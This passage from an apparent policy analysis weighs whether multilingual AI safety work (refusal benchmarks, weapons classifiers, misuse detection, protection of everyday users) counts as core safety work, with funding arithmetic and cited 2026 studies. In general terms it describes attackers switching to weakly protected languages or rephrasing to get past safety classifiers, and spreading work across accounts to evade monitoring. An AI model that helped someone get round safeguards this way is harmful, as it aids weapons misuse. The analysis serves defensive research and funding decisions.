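Judging the language commitment would require separate safety results for each language. Companies have good reason to keep the questions in their weapons tests secret, and might also withhold the names of the languages where their safeguards are weakest. But they could follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to publish their methods and overall results. They could also report how many languages they tested and how many fell below their own standard.

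## Deciding whether the work counts as core safety work

Multilingual safeguards have to compete for money and staff with everything else a lab could do about safety. Foundations face a similar choice between grants. They commonly weigh the size of the harm, how neglected the problem is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much of the harm extra effort would remove. One way to combine these is:

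harm prevented = size of the harm × share removed by each 1% rise in spending × percentage rise the grant buys

Suppose one field receives $2 million a year and another receives $50 million. A $1 million grant raises spending by 50% in the first and 2% in the second. If each 1% rise in spending removes 0.1% of the harm in either field, the grant removes 5% of the harm in the less-funded field but only 0.2% in the better-funded one. The less-funded field is the better choice unless its harm is less than a twenty-fifth of the other field's.

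For catastrophic misuse, the size of the harm in this formula is only the risk that closing the safety gap would remove. That amount may be close to zero while attackers have easier routes.

### Another refusal benchmark

A benchmark doesn't prevent harm by itself. The argument for a new one is that developers don't know where their models' refusals are weak and would fix the weaknesses if they did.

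Safety research as a whole still neglects languages other than English. Yong and colleagues counted 118 English-only safety papers at a leading group of language-technology conferences in 2024, and 35 that covered any other language. The difference had grown from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, though the share covering other languages barely changed between 2023 (24%) and 2024 (23%).

Refusal benchmarks are less neglected. Besides MultiJail (3,150 prompts), Zhang and colleagues list XSafety (about 28,000 prompts in ten languages), M-ALERT (75,000 prompts in five European languages), and LinguaSafe (12 languages).

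If the strongest models do well, another such test would be a low priority. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compared 14 models on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, had the maximum safety score of 1.00 on both sets. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower on the four-language set.

The four-language score somewhat understates the gaps because it includes English. In the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53, the other three languages must have averaged about 0.49, which is 0.16 below English. A score could also round to 1.00 despite 13 complete failures among 2,680 answers. If all 13 were in one language, the failure rate in that language would be about 2%. Even so, the makers of the strongest models would probably learn little from another test of this kind.

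A benchmark that measured something other than refusal could be more valuable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for reducing safety to whether a model refuses, and for judging free-form text, in which poor grammar can be mistaken for poor safety. It instead compares the probabilities a model assigns to fixed answers. A multilingual test of whether answers about weapons are usable would also fill a gap, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that public benchmarks for weapons and advanced hacking are especially concentrated in English.

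### Classifier coverage for biology and cyber

The argument for improving classifiers is that attackers can choose a language the classifiers read badly. English results are a poor guide to this risk. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of safety classifiers for African languages, found that every model family scored highest in English. One reached 98.56 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. The researchers call such English results a "deceptive ceiling".

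The problem looks fairly tractable. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes running a 17-language test at every major stage of training and using the gap from English as the main warning sign. It argues that a classifier can fail even in languages it can reason in, because its training never had it make judgements in them. If so, more training examples in those languages should help. A lab could monitor its weapons classifier the same way, using its own confidential questions. A foundation can do less because it can't retrain a lab's classifier, but it could pay to train people who know both the science and the language.

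This work would become a low priority if a lab showed that its classifiers already catch as much in other languages as in English, or if attackers had an easier route. Open-weight models may often provide that route. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts them 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed models. Blocking an attacker who prompts the newest closed model in Swahili may therefore delay them by less than a year. The delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to fix vulnerable software, and a lab can gain it again with each new model.

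### Detecting misuse in other languages

Threat reports contain no clear case of someone using a weakly protected language to get help with a weapon, but providers may be worse at noticing such people. This uncertainty is the reason to work on detection, which could stop attackers and provide evidence for deciding how much to spend on classifiers.

*One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) aims to recognise the intention behind a jailbreak regardless of its language. That alone won't expose every malicious user. Casper and colleagues point out that these users can disguise their work and spread it over several accounts, and that monitoring can also obstruct legitimate safety testers. They call for methods that find risky behaviour with few false alarms.

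A lab could run a cheap study to find out whether it needs a large detection programme. It could rerun requests from banned accounts in English to see whether the attackers would have got the same help, and use outside tips to compare detection rates between languages. If the help was the same and detection was equally good in every language, further spending would be a low priority. Suppose the study costs $200,000 and has a 30% chance of showing that a planned $5 million programme is unnecessary. It would save an average of $1.5 million, well over its cost, so a funder should pay for the study first.

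### Protecting everyday users

The case for protecting everyday users rests on fairness, consumer protection and the number of people already exposed to unsafe answers, and it requires no assumptions about attackers. This work would be a low priority in a given language if the models people use were already as safe and helpful in that language as in English.

That may be closer to true for stronger models. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models respond to children in English, Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu. It scored safety, emotional support, moral guidance, boundary-setting and whether answers suited the child's stage of development. Several small models did much worse in Urdu, but stronger ones were more stable. A foundation might therefore achieve more by improving a cheap model that schools run themselves than by improving a leading chatbot, but it would first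 need to find out which models children use.

Past work suggests that safety training can help, but can also make a model's answers worse. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024), a policy paper from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests in 101 languages. Human experts found that this cut harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 78–89%, but the general quality of the model's answers fell. Everyday users would get those worse answers, so a project meant to help them has to measure quality as well as refusals.

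### Where institutions place the work

Major documents on AI safety name languages under different headings:

| Document | Where languages come up | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | Uneven abilities, harmful behaviour, jailbreaks, data filtering | Robustness, partly misuse |
| Casper and colleagues | Safety benchmarks, data filtering | Safety testing in general, partly misuse |
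| Frontier Model Forum | Tests for weapons and advanced hacking | Misuse |

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. They kept languages partly as a robustness problem, because chatbots are more likely to act harmfully in languages that are scarce in their training data. They add that fairness is also relevant, since many of these languages are spoken mainly in the Global South. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so leaving out bias doesn't mean they consider fairness unimportant.

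They leave broader concerns such as human rights and fairness partly to a United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has separate domains for security, for human rights, and for culture, autonomy and child safety. Multilingual work could reasonably belong in any of them.

The Singapore document came out of a meeting in May with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. In it, Casper and colleagues list testing "across many languages" as one of four persistent challenges for benchmarks. They cite the 2024 study that separated accidental from deliberate misuse, so such testing could address either kind. They also want training-data filters that work across the internet's many languages. But their priorities for biological and cyber misuse don't mention languages, and neither do their sections on robustness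 and monitoring.

Casper and colleagues' silence on multilingual work does not mean they rejected it. Their priorities include uplift studies and harder hacking tests, which researchers could run in any language. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum sat on the steering committee, and the Forum published a brief in the same month urging multilingual tests for these risks. Casper and colleagues also acknowledge that they drafted the report in English and that contributors disagreed about how to rank its research goals.

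Government institutes have done some multilingual work, including the joint test led by Singapore's AI safety institute, which covered crime and privacy but not weapons. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for keeping advanced AI safe and consistent with human interests. Researchers can apply for up to £1 million each, according to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

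Private funders have offered larger sums. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months in 2025. It cited the risk that AI systems might pursue unintended goals as a reason to prepare. The organization, now called Coefficient Giving, has invited proposals for harder and more realistic tests of harmful tasks, and a multilingual test could qualify.

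Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered grants of up to $5 million in 2026 for research on how to understand and control risks from leading AI systems. According to Oregon State University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*, one aim is to explain why models learn goals that fail under "distribution shift", a change from training conditions. Switching from English to Hausa can be such a change. An applicant would probably make a stronger case by showing what the switch reveals about models in general than by citing the number of Hausa speakers.

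### What the catastrophic label changes

The case for treating multilingual work as protection against catastrophe is that attackers can bypass expensive English defences by switching to one weakly defended language. In the earlier example of 400 successful attackers, hardening only English stopped 10.

Ordinary quality targets can miss this weakness because they are often averages across languages. Yong and colleagues reanalysed harmlessness scores for several older models in up to ten languages. The model with the best average, 85.6, scored 62.6 in its worst language. Another model averaged 82.2 but never fell below 70.1. A security team worried about attackers who switch languages would choose the second model, even though a product team that looked only at averages would choose the first.

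The label can also draw money away from work such as screening DNA orders. Casper and colleagues list this screening as a priority, and it works no matter what language an attacker used with a model.

Justifying multilingual safety work as a way to prevent catastrophe can also hide a good fairness reason for doing it. If a foundation funds safer answers in Swahili to prevent a pandemic and then learns that attackers use English, it may end the project even though Swahili speakers still need safer answers.

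Casper and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify research that brings no net safety benefit. Their warning concerns the oversight of very capable AI, but multilingual training carries a similar risk because it can improve a model's abilities along with its refusals. In the earlier scoring example, language C had a technical skill of 0.50 and an excess safeguard failure of 0.30, so its value to an attacker was 0.15. If new training raised the skill to 0.90 and cut the excess failure to 0.20, that value would rise to 0.18 (0.90 × 0.20). Everyday users would get better and safer answers, but the language would also become more useful to attackers.

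The label "core safety work" suits particular projects better than multilingual safety as a whole. A lab could reserve it for projects that close gaps in its biology and cyber defences, where those gaps would become an attacker's easiest route once the defences in English are hard to get past. Protection for everyday users should have its own budget and targets, so that it doesn't depend on what the lab learns about attackers.

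### Work that serves both aims

Separate budgets can leave a worthwhile project unfunded. Suppose a set of expert-checked translations costs $1 million. A funder concerned with catastrophic risk values it at $600,000, and one concerned with digital inclusion values it at $700,000. Neither would fund it alone, but it is worth $1.3 million to them together, so they should share the cost.

There is some evidence that work on local harms has wider benefits. Peppin and colleagues describe a project in which paid native speakers wrote harmful prompts in eight languages and marked each harm as global, if people anywhere would recognise it, or local, if it depended on a particular culture or history. Training on the local harms also made models better at handling the global ones. Whether this extends to requests about weapons is unknown.

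Monitoring can also serve both groups. Casper and colleagues note that it can identify both malicious users and vulnerable people whom a chatbot may be harming psychologically. A lab that hired Hausa-speaking reviewers could use them for both purposes, though users in distress would need help rather than a ban.

Multilingual tests can also expose weaknesses in English. If a classifier blocks an English request but allows a faithful translation, it may be detecting the wording of known attacks rather than what makes them dangerous. An attacker could then get past it by rephrasing the request in English. But the translation may also get through because the classifier works poorly in that language.

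Researchers could tell these explanations apart by taking 300 English requests that the classifier blocks, then translating each one and also rephrasing it in English. Suppose the classifier misses 60 of the translations and 30 of the rephrased versions. If the failures were unrelated, it would miss both versions of only about six requests (300 × 20% × 10%). If it missed both versions of 20 requests, failures in translation would help predict failures in English. Testing translations would then be useful even to a lab that expected every serious attacker to write in English.
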